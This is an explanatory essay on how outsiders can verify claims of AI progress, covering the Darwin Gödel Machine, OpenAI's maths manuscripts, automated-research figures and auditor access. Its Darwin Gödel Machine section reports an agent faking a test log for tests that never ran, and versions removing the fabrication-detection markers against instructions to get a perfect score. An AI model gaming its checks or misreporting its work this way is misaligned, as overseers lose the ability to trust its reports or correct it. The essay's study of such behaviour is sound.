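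Sakana published its kernels, so others could still use them after its headline claim failed. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) uses 59 problems to compare a newer system with Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each problem, the researchers took the fastest kernel that Sakana had marked as correct and reviewed it for gaming. If it failed the review, they moved on to the next fastest.

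### A system that faked its test log

The Darwin Gödel Machine, from Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia, is a programming agent that rewrites its own code. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, test each change on a coding benchmark instead. Each round works as follows:

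1. The software picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent reads the logs of its own tests, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code.
3. The software tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. The language model inside the agent never changed, so the system had improved only its harness.

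Several checks suggest that the gains were real. The improved harness raised scores even when the researchers put a different model inside it. A version developed only on Python tasks also did better in other languages. Results were worse in a control experiment where one fixed agent made all the changes, which suggests that the agents had become better at improving agents. The size of the SWE-bench gain is less certain. Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because they believed every task in it was solvable, but OpenAI later found serious faults in many of the tasks.

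The system also misreported its work. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that an agent wrote a fake log showing that its code had passed tests that never ran. The log then became part of the agent's input, so the agent later treated the code as tested. The researchers gave the system a score for avoiding such fabrications and asked it to improve that score. Some versions fabricated less. Others removed the markers that the researchers used to detect fabrication, although the instructions forbade this, and one of them got a perfect score.

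The researchers caught this because the archive records every change to every agent, so they could see how the perfect score came about. Like Lenat, they had kept the system from changing some code, including the rules for choosing agents and maintaining the archive, but they had not protected the markers.

### Results that are cheap to check

Some claims are much easier to check than others. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 is the answer takes one multiplication. The check works even if the person or machine that found the numbers is untrustworthy.

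| Claim | How to check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A program runs faster | Run the old and new versions on new inputs | Errors on inputs that nobody tried |
| A formal proof is valid | Run a proof checker | A statement that does not mean what people think |
| A proof in ordinary language is valid | Have specialists read it | A subtle mistake |
| A result is new | Search the literature and ask experts | An obscure earlier publication |
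| An enzyme works as described | Repeat the experiment in another laboratory | Who deserves credit for the discovery |

Someone who runs a proof checker doesn't need to understand the proof, but does need to read the statement being proved and the definitions it uses. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. A theorem that relies on such a subtraction may be valid but mean something different from what a mathematician expects.

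In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many come with formal proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports that the manuscripts include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

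If a specialist needed two weeks to check each of the 722 manuscripts, checking them all would take about 28 years of work. Formal proofs are especially valuable with this many manuscripts because a computer can check them far more quickly, so people can concentrate on the statements and on the manuscripts without such proofs.

Valid proofs would be strong evidence that the model, with whatever help it had, can produce new mathematics, but they wouldn't show how often it succeeds. As long as OpenAI keeps the model private, outsiders can check its proofs but can't test it on new problems.

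A proof checker also does not test whether a result is new. It would have accepted correct proofs for the Erdős problems that an OpenAI executive credited GPT-5 with solving in 2025, even though the model had found the solutions in published papers.

Credit is harder still to establish when a model works from people's unpublished findings. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. A research group in Copenhagen responded that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

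Repeating the experiments could confirm that the enzymes work as described, but it wouldn't settle who discovered them. The best evidence for that would be a complete record of what the Copenhagen group gave Claude and what Claude added. If the main idea was already in the group's material, Claude's contribution may have been useful without being a discovery.

### Claims that AI is doing AI research

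Developers' claims about automating their own research are among the hardest to check, because the work happens inside the company. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company acknowledged that it used its own models to rate the work.

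A model may overrate work by a similar model. But a rater that was generally too generous would also have produced a high figure in February. If Anthropic used the same rater and standard both times, the rater wrongly credited Claude with at most about 1% of February's work. The rise could still be misleading if Claude had become better at writing reports that looked like a project leader's work. People could test this by rating a random sample of the work without seeing the model's verdicts. About 300 pieces would be enough to estimate a share of 26% to within 5 percentage points.

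An accurate share could also give the wrong impression. Suppose people at a company lead 100 projects and Claude then starts 35 more that nobody would otherwise have attempted. Claude now leads 26% of the projects, but people still lead 100. The extra projects may be valuable, or people may have had good reason to skip them.

Anthropic has also reported a 52-fold speed-up on one task, but no sustained doubling of its overall rate of progress. These findings are compatible. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor s and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

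1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

With s = 52, this gives:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 1.96 times |
| 90% | 8.5 times |

A 52-fold speed-up must therefore apply to slightly more than half the work to double the overall pace. The formula assumes the steps happen one after another and the amount of work stays the same. If researchers run many more experiments because each takes less time, progress may speed up less than the formula suggests. A new idea that makes other steps unnecessary could speed it up more.

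The finding of no sustained doubling also comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can't confirm it either. But it is less flattering than the other two figures, so the company had less reason to exaggerate it. A developer might still want to understate its progress if a higher figure would bring stricter safety requirements.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements.

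Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, since an intern also needs supervision. But the definition covers both a system that needs one short correction and one that a researcher has to rescue repeatedly. To tell these apart, an outsider would need to know how long people spent helping and what they did.

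*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports a less impressive result from an independent test. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

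The original authors understood the questions unusually well, although they may have preferred their own approach. The bigger limitation is the small number of cases, since an agent that succeeded 77% of the time would still fail twice in a row about one time in twenty. The study is therefore better evidence about how agents fail than about how often. It also doesn't contradict OpenAI, whose definition covers well-defined tasks, whereas these agents had to decide how to pursue an open question.

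### What outside auditors need

An auditor can confirm more of a developer's claim with each additional kind of access:

| Access | What an auditor can confirm | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Whether a score can be repeated and whether it holds on new questions | Whether the model is holding back |
| Weights and activations | Whether further training reveals hidden ability, and whether the model shows internal signs of suspecting a test | Where an ability came from |
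| Logs of tests and everyday use | Whether the system cheated, how many attempts it made and how much people helped | Whether the logs are complete |
| Training records | Whether test material leaked into the data and how many versions the developer tried | Whether the records are complete |

Access to the weights also lets an auditor confirm which model a score belongs to. A short program can compute a fingerprint of the weights, a string of characters that changes if any weight changes. If the tested and released models have the same fingerprint, their weights are identical. This check would have shown that the Llama 4 version Meta entered on LMArena differed from the one it released.

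To check a claim about automated research, an auditor needs logs of the work more than the model's weights. An auditor with Claude's weights could test its abilities but still wouldn't know what share of Anthropic's projects it led. The auditor also has to choose which logs to sample, because a developer could otherwise supply only its best examples.

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Anyone who steals the weights has the whole product and can remove its safety training. Logs may contain customers' private data or reveal research plans, and training records may expose trade secrets or help someone suing over copyright. Auditors of dangerous abilities often need a version without safety filters, which would be particularly harmful if it leaked. Helping auditors also takes time from staff who may be preparing a launch.

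These are stronger reasons for controlling access than for refusing it. An auditor can work on the developer's premises, or write tests that the developer runs while the auditor watches. Either way, the weights and logs never leave the building. But auditors who rely on a developer's cooperation may hesitate to criticise it. The terms for publishing the findings also matter. Anthropic, for example, could review and edit the summary of METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

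In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would match the commitment. These evaluators could in principle inspect everything in the table, but how much they can confirm will depend on which records they are allowed to see, whether they can choose their own samples and whether they can publish without the company's approval.

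Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* reports that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Auditing a company's controls is also different from checking its claims about progress, because a company could follow all its safety procedures and still publish a misleading benchmark score.

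The laws are also mainly about safety. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them, including their source code, when it investigates compliance or serious risks. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and disclose how much they involved outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires safety plans and incident reports.

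None of these laws gives a customer or investor the right to check whether a model has improved as much as its developer claims. A contract can provide for such a check, as Microsoft and OpenAI's agreement does for any declaration of AGI. But without access to logs and training records, even an expert panel would have to take the developer's word for how much people had helped the system and what data it had been given before the tests.
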